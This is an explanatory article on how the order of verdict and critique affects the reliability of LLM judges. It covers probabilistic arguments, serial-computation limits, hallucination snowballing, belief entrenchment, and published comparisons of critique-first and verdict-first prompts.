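# How stating the verdict before the critique affects the reliability of LLM judges

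## What is a verdict-first judge?

A verdict-first judge is an LLM judge that writes its verdict before its critique. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to assess outputs, usually those of other language models. Its main output is the verdict, which can be a preferred response, a score, or a true or false on some requirement. Most judges also write a critique, which gives their stated reasons for the verdict. A judge that writes the critique before the verdict is called critique-first.

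### What people use LLM judges for

Open-ended answers are hard to mark automatically. Older metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so they can score a wrong answer above a correct one. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) give the example of a question that asks how many albums a band that released two would have produced if it had made two more. One answer is "4". The other gives only the band's name and the word "produced" before breaking off. ROUGE-1, a word-overlap metric, gives the correct answer 0.00 and the fragment 0.30, because the fragment repeats words from the reference. JudgeLM, the model that the researchers trained as a judge, gave the correct answer 10 and the fragment 1.

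Human raters would get this right too, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. *FairJudge* (2026) lists two main uses for LLM judges: evaluating models, and alignment from preferences (training a model towards the responses that a judge prefers). Developers also use a judge to pick the best of several responses to show a user.

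There are two basic judging tasks. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one response and scores it. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison scales badly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences and tend to shift more when the judge model changes.

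Pairwise judges also suffer from position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, with ChatGPT on 80 questions. Vicuna-13B won 51.3% of them when its answer came first and 23.8% when the same answer came second.

A newer form of single-answer grading uses a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the question. A rubric criterion is one checkable requirement, such as "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious". In the set-up that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe, the judge sees the question, the response and one criterion, and returns True or False. Each criterion *k* carries a weight *w*, and the verdicts *z* combine into a single reward for the response:

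$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The symbol 𝕀 is 1 when the verdict is True and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −2, and the judge returns True, False and True. The reward is (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. If the judge had returned False on the fault, the reward would have been 0.625, so a single wrong verdict can change the reward by 0.25 in this example.

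The judge can also take the whole rubric in one call and return a verdict for each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses one criterion per call to avoid halo effects, where an impression formed on one criterion affects the verdicts on the others.

### One item in three formats

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process, never changing earlier tokens.

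A verdict can depend on a critique only if the critique comes first. Chiang and Lee (2023) point out in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* that when a model gives its rating first, stopping it right after the rating would not change the rating.

The hospital criterion comes from the judge prompt in the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper. A user asks whether to go to the hospital if unconscious, and the assistant answers that the user should just stay at home until they magically get better. The response fails the criterion, so the correct verdict is false.

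Below are three outputs that a judge could give. The field names and their order follow the researchers' templates, while the wording of the critique is only illustrative. The default template is critique-first:

```json
{
  "explanation": "The reply advises staying at home and never mentions seeking hospital care.",
  "criteria_met": false
}
```

The verdict-first template swaps the two fields, and tells the judge to generate the verdict before the explanation:

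```json
{
  "criteria_met": false,
  "explanation": "The reply advises staying at home and never mentions seeking hospital care."
}
```

In the verdict-only template the explanation stays empty. The field survives so that the same software can read all three outputs, and the prompt forbids any reasoning in it:

```json
{
  "criteria_met": false,
  "explanation": ""
}
```

To a program that reads the JSON, the first two outputs hold identical data. They differ for the model that writes them. When a critique-first judge reaches the word "false", the text already contains a sentence about staying at home, and that sentence all but dictates the verdict. A verdict-first judge reaches the same word with nothing before it except the prompt and the name of the field. (The templates differ in one other small way. The verdict-first version asks for a "brief justification", where the default asks for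 a string explaining why, so the critiques may differ in length as well as in position.)

The order hardly matters on an item this easy, but other criteria take more work. Under the prompt's instructions, the judge should return true only if the response satisfies every part of a criterion, but should treat lists that begin with "such as" as examples. One sample criterion requires the response to state that oral iron supplements can cause unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects, such as nausea, vomiting and constipation, so a response that mentions only cramps still passes. A critique-first judge can work through these rules in writing before it decides, while a verdict-first judge has to apply them correctly without that step.

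A reasoning judge generates a reasoning trace before its visible answer, so it can deliberate at length and still print its verdict first. The order of the visible fields therefore doesn't show what came before the decision. This setup is common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, for example, left reasoning effort at the vendors' defaults in its main runs, which meant medium effort for the Gemini judge.

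### Where the two orders came from

Both orders go back to 2023, and the verdict-first prompt came slightly earlier. In March of that year LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and several other universities, released the Vicuna chatbot and needed a way to show how good it was. According to the announcement post, *Vicuna*, the team used GPT-4 to generate questions in eight categories and selected ten for each. They then collected answers from five chatbots and had GPT-4 rate them out of 10 and explain its ratings. They called the method "not yet a rigorous approach". Wang and colleagues reprint the prompt, which told GPT-4 to begin with a single line containing only the two scores and to give its explanation on the next line.

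By May, Wang and colleagues had objected to asking for scores first and rewritten the prompt so that the explanation (they call it "evaluation evidence") came before the scores. In June the Vicuna team published a fuller study, the MT-Bench paper by Zheng and colleagues. Its default pairwise prompt also puts the explanation first, telling the judge to compare the two responses briefly before giving its final verdict as a letter in double square brackets. The prompt for scoring a single answer follows the same order. For maths and reasoning questions, the team added a version in which the judge first solves the problem itself.

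Verdict-first prompts stayed in use after this. In October 2023, Zhu and colleagues introduced JudgeLM, a set of judges with 7 to 33 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgements. They modelled the task as "grading, judging, and reasoning": the judge writes two scores, software determines the winner from them, and the judge then gives reasons if requested. They also tried putting the reasons first on their smallest model. Agreement with GPT-4 was about the same, and they kept scores first because that order was more flexible to use.

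Some judges give only a verdict. G-Eval, an evaluation method from 2023, restricted the model to a number, and the "Vanilla" judge in *JudgeBench* (2024) names its preferred response without having to explain its choice. *JudgeBench* also includes the Arena-Hard judge, which writes its own reference answer and analyses both responses before deciding.

Researchers have never settled on common names for the formats, which makes the literature harder to compare than it should be.

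| Format | Chiang and Lee | Zhu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-first | analyze-rate | explanation-first | Critique+Verdict |
| Verdict-first | rate-explain | score-first | Verdict+Critique |
| Verdict-only | score only | score-first, reasons skipped | Verdict Only |

In 2026 the common default for rubric grading is critique-first. Zhang and colleagues surveyed how earlier work elicits judgements on open-ended tasks. They describe the usual setup, which they also take as their reference setting, as one criterion per call, with a critique followed by a true-or-false verdict. Pairwise work often uses the same order. For example, the main prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the judge explain in detail before it gives a verdict. Using a verdict-first judge for rubric grading is therefore a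 departure from the norm, and presumably a deliberate one.

### Reasons for putting the verdict first

One reason to put the verdict first is that it saves time if the judge stops there. Zhu and colleagues report that skipping the reasons cut a run over 5,000 answer pairs from 6 hours 40 minutes to 24 minutes. The saving comes entirely from not writing the critique, so a verdict-first judge that still writes one of the same length takes as long as a critique-first judge.

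Putting the verdict first also makes the output easier to parse. With the Vicuna prompt, a script could read the first line and ignore the rest. When the critique comes first, the script has to find the verdict at the end of free text, which is why prompts ask for conspicuous markers like double square brackets. If the judge reaches its length limit during the critique, it never gives a verdict. Still, putting the scores first does not guarantee that they appear. When Zhu and colleagues ran Vicuna-13B as a judge without fine-tuning, it failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the questions.

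Some evaluators go further and generate no text. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each verdict as its first token and take the likelier one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, note that this takes little compute but relies on the judge opening with a verdict, which some judges often don't do.

The last reason for putting the verdict first is that a critique written before the verdict influences it, and the critique may be bad. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge can base its verdict on a mistake in its own critique. They offer this as a possible explanation for their finding that models trained against a verdict-first judge mostly scored higher.

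One item in their prompt illustrates how writing the critique first could lead a judge to the wrong verdict. A user asks whether smoking is good for you, and the assistant correctly says that it is bad. The criterion describes a fault, "fails to give the user accurate information", so the right verdict is "false" because the fault is absent. A weak judge might begin its critique by noting that the assistant gave accurate information, continue approvingly, and finish with "true" because that sounds like the mark for a good answer. A verdict-first judge could make the same error, but its critique would not be the cause because it would not have been written yet.

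### The worry about the critique

Wang and colleagues raised the main objection to verdict-first judging in 2023, soon after the format appeared. They argued that, because LLMs write from left to right, a conclusion that comes first is "not supported by the explanation generated afterward". The critique might then only justify a verdict the model has already given.

If the judge writes "true" by mistake for the hospital item, it generates the whole critique from a text in which the response has already passed. It may well write a defense of the response, perhaps that the assistant answered the question directly and gave clear advice about where the user should stay. It might instead write a critique that identifies the problem and contradicts the verdict, but the verdict field would still read "true".

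This matters most to people who read the critiques. Zheng and colleagues name scalability and explainability as the two key benefits of LLM judges, and a developer who wants to know why a response failed will look at the stated reasons. Those reasons are useful if the critique is a faithful explanation, one that reports what determined the verdict. A rationalisation, which is a plausible defence that leaves out what determined the verdict, is much less useful because it can be as convincing for a wrong verdict as for a right one.

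Critique-first judges may have the same problem, because a model can lean towards a verdict before it writes anything and then produce a critique that supports it. Some users of verdict-first judges also don't need a faithful critique. If they only want a score that agrees with human raters, they can test that agreement directly and treat the critique as optional, which is roughly how Zhu and colleagues set up JudgeLM.

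## Why would the order change the verdict?

The order can change the verdict because the two formats use different prompts and produce different texts, and a critique that comes first gives the model extra steps of computation before it produces the verdict. If a judge drew its verdicts and critiques from one consistent set of probabilities, it would return each verdict as often in one order as in the other, but real judges don't meet that condition.

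### The two factorisations

Write *x* for everything in the prompt (the question, the response and the criterion), *v* for the verdict and *c* for the critique. A verdict-first judge draws a verdict, then a critique that follows from it:

$$p(v, c \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, v)$$

A critique-first judge draws the critique, then the verdict:

$$p(v, c \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, c)$$

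The vertical bar means "given". By the chain rule of probability, both products equal the same joint probability, the chance of getting this verdict together with this critique. To find how often the critique-first judge reaches a verdict, whatever it wrote on the way, add up over all possible critiques:

$$\sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, c) = p(v \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the verdict-first judge's probability of the same verdict. Expected accuracy would therefore be the same too.

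Here is an invented judge whose critiques of one response are either favourable or unfavourable:

| | Verdict true | Verdict false |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable critique | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Unfavourable critique | 0.08 | 0.32 |

When the judge gives its verdict first, it returns true with probability 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. When it writes the critique first, the critique is favourable 60% of the time, and the judge then returns true 90% of the time. The other 40% of the time the critique is unfavourable, and the judge then returns true 20% of the time. The overall probability of true is therefore 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2, which is also 0.62.

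The order can change the verdict because an LLM judge is not an ideal reasoner. The judge writes the critique from the prompt (plus some randomness in sampling), so the critique contains no information that the prompt lacked. An ideal reasoner would already have taken into account everything the critique could point out.

The same table also shows why a verdict-first judge's critiques tend to support its mistakes. Suppose the right verdict is true but the judge draws false. Its critique will then be unfavourable with probability 0.32/0.38, or 84%, although only 40% of its critiques are unfavourable overall. Even a perfectly consistent judge would therefore usually follow a wrong verdict with a critique that supports it, so such critiques don't show that putting the verdict first caused the error.

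The equality holds only for judges that sample from their probabilities. Many judges run at temperature 0, where they always take the most likely next token, and then the order can matter even for a consistent judge. Suppose there are three possible critiques with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the first always leads to true and the other two always lead to false. The judge returns false if it gives the verdict first, because false has a total probability of 0.6. If it writes the critique first, it picks the most likely critique and returns true.

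### Two prompts, two distributions

The bigger problem is that no single joint distribution covers both formats. A verdict followed by a critique is a different string from the same critique followed by the same verdict, and a different prompt asks for each. If *x*ᵥ is the verdict-first prompt and *x*꜀ the critique-first prompt, the comparison is really between these two quantities:

$$p(v \mid x_V) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_c p(c \mid x_C)\, p(v \mid x_C, c)$$

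The chain rule doesn't connect them. Training might bring them close together, but nothing forces them to be equal.

Experiments on token order suggest that models do fall short of this kind of consistency. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues proved that a well-defined distribution gives a text the same probability whatever order its tokens are predicted in. They trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, some reading forwards, some backwards and some in a fixed scrambled order. Texts that were harder for the forward models to predict were also harder for the backward models (the correlation was above 0.99), but the forward models consistently predicted slightly better, and the gap grew with model size. The scrambled models did far worse than either.

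Those were separate models, so the gap could come from how easily each order can be learned. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) varied the order within one model, LLaDA-2.1-mini. This is a diffusion language model, which can fill in masked tokens in different orders. Yao scored the same 1,000 continuations along several orders, and the average log-probability ranged from −3.00 to −3.49 nats per token. That is a factor of about 1.6 in each token's probability, on average. The lowest figure came from an artificial order that always revealed the token the model was least sure of, so ordinary orders would differ by less.

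*σ-GPTs* (2024) explains that order wouldn't matter to a model that had learned the distribution perfectly, but it can matter in practice because models are imperfect and their data is finite. None of this work involves a judge, and reordering individual tokens is a more drastic change than swapping the verdict and the critique. The work therefore gives no estimate of how far a judge's verdicts would shift, or in which direction.

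### More computation before the verdict

The second departure does have a direction, at least for hard items. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. A verdict-first judge without a reasoning trace has to reach its verdict in one pass, or a few if the verdict takes several tokens. A critique-first judge gets another pass for every token of the critique, and each pass can use the tokens already produced. *σ-GPTs* describes tokens between a question and its answer as extra working memory.

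Some problems seem to require working through steps before answering. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) cites a theoretical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer of bounded precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single generation step. These are problems that break up very well into parts that can be solved in parallel. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, working out whether a series of flights connects two cities is outside that class.

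The limit applies only above a certain problem size. Checking whether a reply tells an unconscious user to go to hospital is surely far below that size, but verifying a long proof or tracing a program may well reach it. In those cases the argument about the ideal reasoner fails, because the critique can contain conclusions that the model couldn't have computed in one pass, even though it adds no information. A reasoning judge gets its extra passes in the trace, so it should gain little of this advantage from writing the critique first.

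### When a critique helps and when it misleads

The extra steps help only if they go somewhere useful. A critique-first judge conditions its verdict on whatever it has written, including its mistakes.

Take another invented judge. Its direct verdicts are right 70% of the time. After a sound critique its verdict is right 95% of the time, and after a misleading one 40%. If *s* is the share of critiques that are sound, its critique-first accuracy is

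$$0.95s + 0.40(1 - s) = 0.40 + 0.55s$$

With 60% sound critiques, critique-first reaches 73% and beats the direct verdict. With 40% it falls to 62% and loses. The two formats break even where 0.40 + 0.55*s* = 0.70, at about 55% sound critiques. More generally, if *d* is the accuracy of direct verdicts, *g* the accuracy after a sound critique and *m* the accuracy after a misleading one, the break-even share is

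$$s^* = \frac{d - m}{g - m}$$

Changing one number at a time shows what the threshold depends on (all the figures are again invented):

| Judge | Direct | After sound critique | After misleading critique | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 70% | 95% | 40% | 55% |
| Better direct verdicts | 85% | 95% | 40% | 82% |
| Worse direct verdicts | 55% | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| Less swayed by its own bad critiques | 70% | 95% | 60% | 29% |

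This complicates the suggestion from Zhang and colleagues that weaker judges are misled by their own critiques. A weaker judge presumably writes fewer sound critiques, which makes critique-first less reliable. But its direct verdicts are probably worse too, so a smaller share of its critiques must be sound for critique-first to do better. Their explanation works only if critique quality falls faster than the accuracy of direct verdicts as judges get weaker. That could easily be true of small models, but it would need to be measured.

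Some of the errors that follow a misleading critique may also have happened without it. Judges probably write most of their misleading critiques on hard items. If the invented judge's direct verdicts were also right only 40% of the time on those items, the misleading critiques did not lower its accuracy. Testing whether the critique causes the errors requires an experiment that changes the reasoning and keeps the item the same.

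Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, ran an experiment on competition maths problems. They took a model's own correct solution, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. They then put this text at the start of the model's reasoning, followed by "Alternatively", and let the model continue. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered correctly 94.8% of the time after the unaltered solution and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Accuracy fell even though both are reasoning models and "Alternatively" suggested trying another approach.

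But the size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of error. When Liao and colleagues tested eight models on their benchmark of faulty first steps, performance fell by at most 11.4%. The altered solutions, by contrast, were close to complete arguments for a wrong number, so they probably resemble a confidently mistaken critique more than a single bad step does.

False statements in a prompt can also override facts that a model knows. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, planted a false fact (such as Sydney being the capital of Australia) among unrelated true statements and then asked about it. In texts of 31 lines, every transformer they tested with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood at least 93% of the time, even on facts it had answered correctly without the text. Mamba models, which have a different design, repeated it less often. At 2.8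 billion parameters, the Mamba model repeated 76.3% of the falsehoods in the long texts, against 95.5% for a transformer trained on the same data. These were small models without instruction tuning, and they repeated the falsehoods partly because the examples in the prompt asked them to answer only from the text. A judge that has just written a false sentence about a response is in a similar position, except that it hasn't been told to trust that sentence.

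### How a later critique can still matter

With ordinary decoding, where the model commits to one token at a time, there are only four ways in which a critique written after the verdict can make a difference:

- The prompt says that an explanation must follow, and this shifts the verdict before the judge has written any explanation.
- Developers train the model on critiques, which changes the weights that produce later verdicts.
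- The software that reads the output takes a later verdict, such as one at the end of the critique, in place of the first.
- Someone feeds the critique into a second judgement.

Chiang and Lee found that ChatGPT's ratings generally agreed better with human ratings when they asked it to explain each rating afterwards than when they asked for a score alone. They hypothesise that the request for an explanation leads ChatGPT to give ratings that are easier to explain, and that ratings close to the human ones are easier to explain.

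Another of their results suggests a simpler possibility, that the gain from asking for an explanation is partly an effect of the prompt's wording. When they asked how good a text was on a scale, without restricting the form of the answer, ChatGPT still replied mostly with a bare number, but its agreement with humans rose on almost every attribute. That prompt didn't ask for an explanation, so wording alone can shift the ratings.

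Training works through shared weights. When developers fine-tune a judge on verdict-first examples, the quantity they minimise for each example is typically

$$-\log p(v \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, v)$$

The second term rewards the model for predicting good critiques. Since the same weights produce both parts, learning to write that a reply never mentions hospital care could make the model better at detecting the omission when it gives its verdict. The training could also have no useful effect, or use up capacity that the verdict needed. JudgeLM was trained on examples of this kind.

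Beam search, a decoding method, is an exception to the list because it keeps several candidate texts going and favours those with the highest overall probability. A text that opened with a different verdict could still be chosen if its critique turned out to be more plausible. Zhang, Press and colleagues suggested beam search as a possible fix for early mistakes but couldn't test it, because OpenAI's interface didn't offer it.

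### The snowballing experiment

Zhang, Press and colleagues tested how two 2023 models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, behaved after committing to an answer. The task was question answering, but the models usually replied in the form of a verdict-first judgement, with a yes or no followed by an explanation.

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions that they expected a transformer to be unable to answer in one step. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the last set listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another, and none did. To justify a wrong answer, a model would have to make a specific false claim, such as an incorrect factorisation or an invented flight.

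Next, the researchers extracted the false claims and put them to the same model in a new session. GPT-4, for example, answered that 10,733 wasn't prime because it was 3 × 3,577. When asked separately whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, it answered no. The researchers called this hallucination snowballing, where an early mistake leads a model into further mistakes it wouldn't otherwise make.

| Average over the three sets | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
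|---|---|---|
| First token was Yes or No | 98.40% | 95.67% |
| Wrong answers | 60.13% | 83.40% |
| False supporting claims rejected when asked separately | 67.37% | 87.03% |
| Wrong answers after "Let's think step by step" | 9.40% | 3.87% |

The last row is the strongest evidence here for reasoning before answering. Adding a single sentence removed most of the errors, as expected from the argument about serial computation, but it didn't remove the snowballing. GPT-4 still made 58 errors in 1,500 questions, and 55 of them came with a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. A false step in the reasoning could now lead to further false claims, as a false answer had before.

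The error rates are hard to interpret because each set had only one correct answer. A general lean towards "yes" or "no" could push a model's score far up or down, and GPT-4's 83.40% error rate is much worse than guessing. The rejection rates have the same problem, because "no" was always the right reply to a false claim. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. ChatGPT rejected 96.6% of its invented flight connections but only 36.9% of its false factorisations. The researchers also chose these questions because they need more than one step, and many grading criteria don't.

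### What later work found

In 2026, Sadi and colleagues revisited the 2023 explanation that a model sticks to its first answer even when it has the knowledge to correct it. They collected 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. The answers came from three instruction-tuned models, but mostly from one with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

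A different wrong fact worked about as well. The models also gave the right answer to only 2 of the 111 questions when asked afresh, so the early commitment was suppressing hardly any knowledge. It did shape what followed, since changing it changed the rest, and none of the original answers went on to correct it. But the models mostly couldn't answer these obscure questions, whereas Zhang, Press and colleagues built theirs around claims that the models could often check. The older explanation may still hold for those. A judge could be in either situation, depending on whether it would recognise the fault in a response if asked about it directly.

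More recent models do question their early beliefs, though it may not help them much. *TuringSpace* (2026), a study of interactive spatial puzzles, traced failed attempts to a wrong belief formed in the first steps. The models questioned that belief at least once in 89.4% of those attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In one example, a model correctly worked out where a falling block would land, then submitted its original choice anyway. The analysis excludes attempts in which the model corrected itself and succeeded, so 7.5% must understate how often correction happens.

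A fairer test would include the successes. The sum over critiques provides one, because it implies that a consistent judge's confidence before the critique equals its average confidence after it. If the judge starts out 70% sure of "true", it should finish at "true" in about seven runs out of ten. If it finishes there in nine out of ten, the critique is adding confidence that the judge could have predicted.

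He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measurement. A separate model reads the start and the end of the reasoning and scores the belief expressed at each point between 0 and 1. The researchers then fit a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

For a consistent reasoner, the slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to push beliefs further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They found it widely across models and prompts, in forecasting, in debates about values, and in using abstracts and reviews to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. In forecasting, where the outcomes were later known, greater entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. The scores measure the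 beliefs expressed in the text, which may differ from the probabilities the model assigns to a verdict token.

Entrenchment isn't universal. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same measure to design tasks and ruled out entrenchment. The models seemed to overwrite most of their initial belief at the first update. But those models kept receiving experimental data, while a judge writing a critique has only the prompt and its own words. The judge's situation is probably closer to the paper-review task, where He and colleagues did find entrenchment.

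## Which order gives more accurate verdicts?

Neither order is reliably more accurate. The few direct comparisons have conflicting results. In 2023, ChatGPT's ratings agreed slightly better with human ratings when it wrote the critique first, though not clearly enough for the researchers to prefer that order. In 2026, a 32-billion-parameter open model agreed better with people when it gave the score first. Removing the critique or the reasoning altogether can have a larger effect than changing the order. In one comparison, small judges were about 10 percentage points less accurate without a reasoning trace. The loss seems to be much smaller when the judge can see a reference answer.

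### How researchers measure a better verdict

When an item has a right answer, researchers can report accuracy, the share of verdicts that match it. Qualities such as fluency have no right answer, so researchers compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings. Pearson's *r* measures how close the two sets of ratings come to a straight line, where 1 is a perfect rising line and 0 is no linear relationship. Kendall's τ uses only the rankings, comparing how often the judge and the people put two items in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders.

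Higher scores don't in themselves improve a judge's result on either measure, so a change of order that raises the scores may make them better, worse or neither. Suppose people rate four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. A judge gives those same scores when it puts the score first, but gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 when it puts its reasons first. Both sets correlate perfectly with the human ratings, although every score in the second set is a point too high. The shift wouldn't matter to a developer who only wants to rank the summaries, but one who accepts everything rated 4 or higher would now accept two summaries instead of one.

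### Critique-first against verdict-first

Later in 2023, after Wang and colleagues had argued for putting the explanation first, Chiang and Lee tested both orders on ChatGPT, using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judge rated news summaries from the SummEval dataset and chatbot replies from Topical-Chat, on four qualities each. For every rating, the researchers sampled 20 outputs and took the average. The prompts shared a task description and criteria but asked for different outputs. These are the correlations with human ratings (Pearson's *r*):

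| Quality | Score only | Verdict-first | Critique-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.344 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.328 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.353 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Replies: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
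| Replies: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Critique-first judging did better on seven of the eight qualities, and its average lead across all eight was 0.046. Much of that lead comes from groundedness, which is whether a reply sticks to the background facts in the prompt. Without groundedness, the average lead falls to 0.032.

Chiang and Lee found no significant difference between the orders. They advised always asking for an explanation and suggested averaging ratings from both prompts. Seven out of eight could be chance, because a split at least that lopsided would turn up about 7% of the time if the order made no difference. Even that calculation treats the eight results as independent, which they aren't, because the judge rated the same texts on four qualities.

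The advantage also depends on the measure. By Kendall's τ, critique-first did better on two of the summary qualities and worse on the other two, with an average difference of −0.002. So the critique-first ratings may have had better spacing without ranking the summaries any better. (For the chatbot replies, the published τ values are identical for both orders on all four qualities, although the Pearson values differ. That looks like a copying error.)

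Asking for an explanation improved the correlation more than changing its position did. Verdict-first averaged 0.123 higher than score-only, more than twice the gap between the two orders. But the open-ended question from the previous section produced most of that gain (0.093), even though ChatGPT mostly answered it with a bare number. If wording alone can change the results this much, a gap of 0.046 between two differently worded prompts is weak evidence about order.

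Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM judge agreed with GPT-4 about equally well whether it gave the verdict or the critique first, which fits with a small or absent effect. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two orders on rubric criteria in their work on training rewards.

The result in favour of verdict-first comes from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), where the LLM judge agreed more with human scores when it gave its score first. The researchers had adapted prompts that asked for an explanation and then a score. They were comparing ways to make a language model write about a chosen topic or avoid toxic language, and needed scores for hundreds of thousands of short texts. The judge, an open instruction-tuned model called OLMo2-32B-IT, scored each text 0, 1 or 2 on one quality at a time, such as fluency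 or whether the chosen topic was present.

They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and treats a difference of two points as twice as bad as a difference of one:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here *D*-observed is the average distance between the judge's score and the person's score for the same text. *D*-chance is the average distance if the two sets of scores were paired at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For fluency, the judge and the person gave the same score to 1,004 texts, differed by one point on 169 and differed by two on 15. *D*-observed was therefore (169 + 2 × 15)/1,188, or 0.17. The kappa was 0.620.

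The judge's agreement with human scores was 0.779 for the presence of the topic, 0.856 for toxicity (on 200 texts), and only 0.456 for whether the text followed its instruction. On instruction following, the judge often gave full marks to texts that just elaborated on the instruction, which people considered a weak response. The researchers did the human scoring themselves, without knowing which method had produced each text. On 30 texts that they all scored, their kappa with each other averaged 0.82.

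All these kappas are for the score-first judge. Macocco and colleagues give no matching figures for the explanation-first version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also changed other parts of the prompts, such as making 2 the desirable score for every quality, and they don't say whether the two versions they compared differed only in order.

The task was also easy for a verdict-first judge. The texts were about 100 tokens long at most, and deciding whether one is about carrots takes little reasoning. A critique could add little useful reasoning but could still lead the judge to a different score. That might explain the result, but the researchers didn't examine the judge's explanations to find out.

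### What the shorter output saves

The change also cut the output Macocco and colleagues needed by 93%, from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10, which is 14 million fewer tokens per 100,000 judgements. They only wanted the scores, and their prompt made the explanation optional, so they could stop the judge almost as soon as it had given a score. Zhu and colleagues got a similar reduction in running time, 94%, by skipping the reasons.

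The saving in money is smaller, because the judge still has to read the prompt. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, write the cost of *N* judgements as

$$C = N(\alpha B_{\text{in}} + \beta B)$$

where *B*-in is the length of the prompt, *B* is the length of the output, and α and β are the prices of an input token and an output token. Suppose an output token costs four times as much as an input token. With a prompt of 300 tokens, cutting the output from 150 tokens to 10 lowers the cost from 900 units to 340, a saving of 62%. With a prompt of 1,911 tokens, the average for the harder pairwise comparisons in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the same cut saves only 22%.

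### Judging without a critique

Comparisons between a critique and no critique are easier to find, but they don't isolate the effect of order. If a critique-first judge beats a verdict-only judge, the critique might have helped because it came before the verdict. The wording of the request for a critique might also have helped, as it seems to have done with ChatGPT, in which case a verdict-first judge would get some of the same benefit.

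In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues removed the critique. They had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, which gives 15 pairs per question. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The main measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The easy set used answers from six models of very different ability, and the hard set used six answers from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

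Most judges became less consistent when the prompt asked for the verdict alone instead of the usual critique followed by a verdict. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed stable or improved. If the 52% refers to the increase in conflicting verdicts, Qwen3-30B's conflicts rose from 41% of pairs to about 63%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges depend more on the explanation, but their own results make this hard to accept as it stands. With explanations, Qwen3-30B was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 on the hard set, with conflicts on 41.3% of pairs against 46.7%. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters to Qwen's 30 billion, so size may explain the difference better than judging skill.

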